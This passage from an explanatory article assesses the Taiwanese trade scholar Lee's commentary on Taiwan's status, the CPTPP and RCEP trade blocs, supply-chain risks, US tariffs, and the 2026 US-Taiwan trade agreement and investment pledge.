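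He was right about the resolution, which decides who represents China at the UN and does not define China's territory. But for the same reason, it can't be used to show that Taiwan is a state. Whether Taiwan is a state depends partly on an old dispute in international law over whether governing a territory and its people is enough, or whether other states must also recognise it.

Lee also wrongly claimed that Taiwan had not been under the jurisdiction of any Chinese government since 1895, when the Qing dynasty ceded it to Japan. The Republic of China governed Taiwan from the mainland from 1945 until 1949, when it lost the civil war and moved to Taipei. Lee's narrower claim about the PRC is correct.

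He ended by asking Europe to accept that Taiwan is a democracy whose people exercise its sovereignty, reject Chinese disinformation and coercion, and expand cooperation on trade, technology and security. The EU's position that month was more cautious. At its summit with China, it reaffirmed its One China policy and opposed any attempt to change the status quo by force or coercion, according to *25th EU-China summit*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This partly met Lee's request on coercion but did not meet his request on sovereignty.

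## Papers and press commentary on supply chains, chips and tariffs

The foreign press has mostly covered Lee as an official. As a researcher, he has appeared mainly in Taiwan's media, which quote him on trade agreements and, since his return to the Center, on supply chains and US–China rivalry. He has also written papers for readers abroad. His known commentary dates from 2021–22 and 2026, before and after his years in government.

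### Trade blocs

In November 2021, Taiwan was about to vote on whether to ban some American pork. Lee told a televised forum that a ban would jeopardise Taiwan's bid to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among 11 Pacific economies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Scholar says pork ban will hurt CPTPP bid* (2021). President Tsai held the same view. Voters rejected the ban a month later, so its effect on the bid is unknown.

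Taiwan accepted the pork but still has not been admitted to the CPTPP. Costa Rica applied almost a year after Taiwan, yet CPTPP members have already announced the "substantive conclusion" of its accession talks, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. All existing members must agree to admit a new one, and China, which has also applied, opposes Taiwan's entry.

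When the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) took effect in January 2022, Lee told Focus Taiwan that its impact on Taiwan could be limited. Six months later, he sounded more worried about exclusion in *CPTPP Membership for Taiwan* (Lee, 2022). He wrote that the CPTPP was perhaps one of the few ways Taiwan could avoid being marginalised in the region, and that its members bought about 21% of Taiwan's exports.

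These two views can be reconciled, even though seven of the 11 CPTPP members are also in RCEP, along with China. Most of Taiwan's electronics already enter other WTO members duty-free under a separate agreement on information technology, so RCEP did little harm to its largest export industry. Makers of machinery or plastics have more to lose, and their losses grow as RCEP members phase out tariffs on each other's goods over many years. "Limited" was a reasonable description of the immediate effect on the whole economy, but probably not of the effect on those industries.

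### Three risks to supply chains

Lee's longest argument about supply chains from this period is *Implications of the Global Supply Chain Reform* (2022), which he wrote for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). It is about Taiwan's contract manufacturers, which make electronics for other companies' brands and had more than half of the world market in many product lines. They had built much of their production in China, but rising costs there, Chinese policies that favoured local competitors, the US-China trade war and the pandemic were pushing them to expand in Taiwan, Southeast Asia, the United States and Europe.

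Lee saw three risks in this change. The first was long-run oversupply, because governments that want factories at home for security reasons will support more of them than the market needs. The second was "supply chain nationalism", in which governments come under pressure to favour suppliers of their own nationality. The third was a split between China and a group of democracies led by the United States.

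Taiwan's most important industry shows no sign of oversupply yet. 三立新聞網's *台灣AI賺爆惹怒川普* (2026) attributes the economy's year-on-year growth of 12.92% in the second quarter of 2026 to worldwide demand for artificial intelligence. But Lee was writing about the long run, and many of the subsidised plants are new or unfinished.

His warning about nationality has proved more accurate. Under the US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), the two sides are to work towards opening public purchasing only to countries that have made the same commitments, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. This favours a group of countries that includes Taiwan, rather than domestic firms.

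The split with China is real but partial. Even in late 2026, Washington was proposing to exempt some Chinese goods from a new tariff because the two governments had listed them for tariff cuts.

### The reciprocal tariff and what replaced it

In his March 2026 paper for the Prospect Foundation, Lee explains the reciprocal tariff that President Trump announced in April 2025. It was meant to charge each country in proportion to its barriers against American goods. Lee points out that the results were not reciprocal in any mathematical sense, since most countries still faced tariffs after agreeing to remove most of their own on American products. Some, including Taiwan, also had to promise investment, a requirement he calls new in recent trade negotiations.

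On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariff did not allow the president to impose tariffs at all. Trump then turned to other laws:

- Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days, without an investigation, to deal with a balance-of-payments problem. Trump used it to put 10% on imports from nearly everywhere. In May a US trade court found this unlawful, but it stopped collection only for the importers that had sued, as JETRO explains.
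- Section 301 of the same act is slower. USTR has to investigate a foreign practice and find that it is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. The resulting tariff lasts four years and can be renewed.
- Section 232 of a different law covers particular products, such as steel or chips, on grounds of national security. The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect it.

Lee described these tools accurately but missed an investigation that mattered a great deal to Taiwan. He expected the new Section 301 cases to deal mainly with drug prices, forced labour and food. USTR (2026) opened investigations into "structural excess capacity" in Taiwan and 15 other economies on 11 March, one day before his paper came out and presumably after he had finished writing it.

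His main warning was that companies could not plan around what he called the "floating" tariff rate, which had changed repeatedly since April 2025 and would change again with each new legal basis. The warning has proved right. The table shows the rates for Taiwanese goods outside the Section 232 categories. The last column gives the total for a product whose normal US duty for all WTO members is 4%.

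| Date | Basis | Rate for Taiwan | Total on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (announced) | Reciprocal tariff | 32% plus normal duty | 36% |
| August 2025 | Reciprocal tariff | 20% plus normal duty | 24% |
| February 2026 (agreed) | ART | 15% including normal duty | 15% |
| 24 February 2026 | Section 122 | 10% plus normal duty | 14% |
| 24 July 2026 | Section 301, forced labour | 10% including normal duty | 10% |
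| November 2026 (proposed) | Section 301, excess capacity | up to 15% including normal duty | up to 15% |

The Supreme Court ruled eight days after Taiwan signed the ART. For any product with a normal duty below 5%, importers paid less under the emergency replacement tariff than under the rate Taiwan had just negotiated, and the replacement also applied to countries without a deal.

### Was the deal a "major achievement"?

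Lee's case for the deal starts from Taiwan's weak position. The United States took 30.9% of Taiwan's exports in 2025, overtaking China at 26%, and exports to the United States grew by 78% in one year. The chipmaker TSMC got 75% of its revenue from customers headquartered in the United States and Canada. Taiwan also had a larger trade surplus with the United States than Japan or South Korea did, fewer political channels to the administration, and less experience of such talks.

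Given all this, Lee writes, the outcome must count as "a major achievement". Taiwan got the same tariff rate as Japan, South Korea and the EU, exemptions for over 2,000 items, and American help in setting up science parks for its companies in the United States. It also gained working contacts with cabinet-level officials. He thinks even the concessions could be useful, since opening the market would force reforms that Taiwan had put off. He was not neutral, since he had left government less than a year earlier for an institute that does research for it, but readers can check his reasons.

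The tariff comparison has held up so far. When the United States imposed its forced-labour tariffs on 60 economies in July 2026, Taiwan and the EU got 10%, while Japan and South Korea got 12.5%. The ART probably helped. USTR's June proposal for the tariffs put Taiwan in the lower-rate group with others that had pledged in similar agreements to ban imports made with forced labour, the Taipei Times reported. But that group also included economies such as Canada and Pakistan, which qualified because they already had a ban, even if they did not enforce it effectively. The advantage was also temporary. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun warned the next day that the rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

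On 25 November USTR (2026) found that manufacturing policies in 14 economies, including Taiwan, were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. The proposed tariff ceilings range from 15% for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU to 35% for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Taiwan would have the same ceiling as the competitors Lee named. Singapore's would drop from 20% to 10%, below Taiwan's, if it concluded its own agreement.

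USTR's reasons include Taiwan's state-backed research, its financing for industry and its use of industrial clusters, according to 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*. This is awkward for Lee's argument, because he had counted American support for Taiwanese-style clusters as one of the deal's benefits. Washington is now treating clusters in Taiwan as an unfair practice after agreeing to help Taiwanese companies build them in the United States.

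### The investment pledge

Lee also writes that Taiwan's pledge to invest US$250 billion in the United States is "proportionate to the relative economic size", and therefore the lowest of the four. It is the lowest in dollars but by far the highest relative to GDP. The table uses the amounts that South Korea (US$350 billion) and the EU (US$600 billion) offered in their 2025 deals, and rounded GDP figures for 2025.

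| Economy | Pledge (US$ billion) | GDP (US$ billion) | Pledge as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 250 | 880 | 28% |
| South Korea | 350 | 1,860 | 19% |
| Japan | 550 | 4,280 | 13% |
| EU | 600 | 21,100 | 3% |

If Taiwan had pledged the same share of GDP as Japan, it would have pledged about US$113 billion. At South Korea's share, it would have pledged about US$166 billion. Small errors in the GDP figures would not change the order. Taiwan also agreed to provide up to US$250 billion in credit support for companies investing in the United States. Including that would bring the total to 57% of GDP, though a guarantee costs nothing unless borrowers default.

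The EU's pledge is mostly an expectation about what private companies will do, while Japan's relies heavily on state-backed finance. Lee could also have argued that Taiwan's pledge is smaller than Japan's or South Korea's per dollar of trade surplus with the United States, since Taiwan has a bigger surplus than either and promised less money.

A better defence of the pledge is that much of the money might have gone to the United States anyway. TSMC alone is investing US$165 billion there, which Lee explains as a way to serve American customers who are expanding at home. If he is right, the pledge cost Taiwan much less than the headline figure. But it is also weaker evidence of skilful negotiation, since Washington may have known this too.

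### Chips, and an agreement not yet in force

The 15% tariff rate that gets most of the attention covers traditional industry and agriculture, which make up a little over 20% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Semiconductors and other information technology make up over 70% and come under Section 232, according to the cabinet's working group on US trade.

The most valuable part of the deal is probably the promise of preferential treatment in any future chip tariff. That promise is in a January 2026 memorandum and does not depend on the law the Supreme Court ruled on. Some Section 232 benefits, including those for car parts and aircraft components, have been taking effect since May. But as of late November, Washington had not announced the main semiconductor tariff, so the value of Taiwan's preference is still unknown. Lee's "major achievement" label may prove right mainly because of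 chips, though his paper contains little about this part of the deal.

Taiwan's legislature has to review the ART before it can take effect, and a US document from May 2026 still described it as not in force. It is unclear whether the legislature has acted since. Lee was therefore premature when he wrote in March that American farm products "are now entering Taiwan tariff-free". His count of exemptions also differs from the government's. Vice Premier Cheng put the number at 1,735 in the ART, rising to 2,231 in the July tariff and 2,232 in the November proposal, though Lee and Cheng may have counted products differently.

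### Objections and the government's reply

In *川普關稅加碼、三強重新分權*, the commentator 鄒志中 (2026) asks what Taiwan got for up to US$500 billion in investment and credit if it still faces new investigations. He notes that Washington lowered its tariff rates for many countries after April 2025, so Taiwan's negotiators can't take credit for the whole fall from 32%. He also asks who will pay if the guaranteed loans go bad, and whether moving money and engineers abroad will weaken the industrial base that makes Taiwan valuable.

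The point about the falling rates is fair, but it weakens the government's argument more than Lee's. Lee mostly compared the deal with what Taiwan's competitors got, and by that comparison Taiwan did as well as they did. The question about the loans is harder to dismiss, and Lee's paper does not discuss the guarantees. He says only that the timetable and procedures for the investment remain uncertain.

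鄒 also criticizes the idea of excess capacity. Germany exported about three quarters of the passenger cars it built in 2025, and nobody concludes from this that its car industry trades unfairly. An economy as small as Taiwan could never use all the chips it makes. USTR's case against Taiwan rests on subsidies and other policies, so this argument does not fully answer it. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* for CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the more practical objection that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to deal with global overcapacity.

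The government replies that the Section 301 cases only provide a new legal basis for the tariff the court struck down, and return Taiwan to the 15% it had negotiated. Until the case ends, Taiwan keeps paying 10%. 郭 (2026) reports in *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* that hearings start on 25 January 2027 and that Cheng expects a final rate early that year. CIER's president had also expected a return to roughly the negotiated rate.

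This reply is reasonable as long as the rate stays at 15%. But the November proposal has a fallback rate of 25% for Taiwan, which USTR could consider if dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments. South Korea faces the same threat. Taiwan's growing surplus adds to the risk, and in August 三立新聞網 reported a warning that the surplus could lead Trump to reopen the deal. If he did, Lee's point about floating rates would look much stronger than his praise for the agreement.

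### Taiwan as "kingmaker"

Lee was more confident in July 2026, when he spoke at a Taipei trade event as senior deputy executive director of CIER's Center for International Trade Policy. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan moving to center stage in fragmented trade order* (2026), he argued that the weakening of the rules-based trading order gives Taiwan more influence. He said Taiwan had little influence under the old order and had to follow standards that others negotiated, but countries now care more about who can make what, and Taiwan can make things they need. He wanted Taiwan to remain a "kingmaker", meaning that others would find it difficult to compete for the top position without it.

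Rules also protect small economies, and the WTO's principle of equal treatment should have protected Taiwan from a tariff set country by country. Lee's March paper said the government had few options because the United States was Taiwan's biggest market, a major source of technology and a crucial security ally. Being indispensable did not spare Taiwan from making the largest pledge relative to its economy, though it may have helped with the chip terms, where Taiwan has the most bargaining power.

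Lee thought the world economy would probably split only in part. He said China and the United States had passed a "divergence point" in some areas, after which rejoining their technologies and supply chains would become more and more expensive. Military and some critical technologies would probably separate further, while much ordinary trade would stay as it was. Other countries would make their own trade-offs between security and efficiency, so he advised Taiwan not to repeat Washington's language everywhere, saying, "You should not go to ASEAN and talk about decoupling."

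That forecast about critical technologies is the closest he came in the speech to discussing AI chips or export controls, and he did not say which controls, if any, he supports.

A month later, Lee told a symposium in Taipei that the United States was decoupling faster than anyone else, according to the news site Newtalk. He defined economic insecurity by three conditions: two economies depend on each other, they are in political conflict, and one is able and inclined to use that dependence as a weapon. He said China met all three, whether or not people in Taiwan liked China. He added that China had a justification under WTO rules ready for every act of economic coercion.

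Lee's definition is useful partly because it applies to other countries too. Taiwan depends heavily on the United States, which has used access to its market to extract investment, but the two are not in political conflict. By Lee's test, Taiwan's dependence on the United States is safer than its dependence on China only as long as Taipei and Washington stay on good terms.

He also predicted that investment in more dispersed supply chains would start to pay off after about three years, and that these chains would eventually cost less than a return to globalisation. In 2022 he had worried that security policies would distort production and cause overproduction. The two positions are compatible if costs are compared from today, because companies have already paid for many of the new plants and would have to pay again to move back. The prediction can't be checked before about 2029, and it could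 fail if the new plants lead to the overproduction he worried about.
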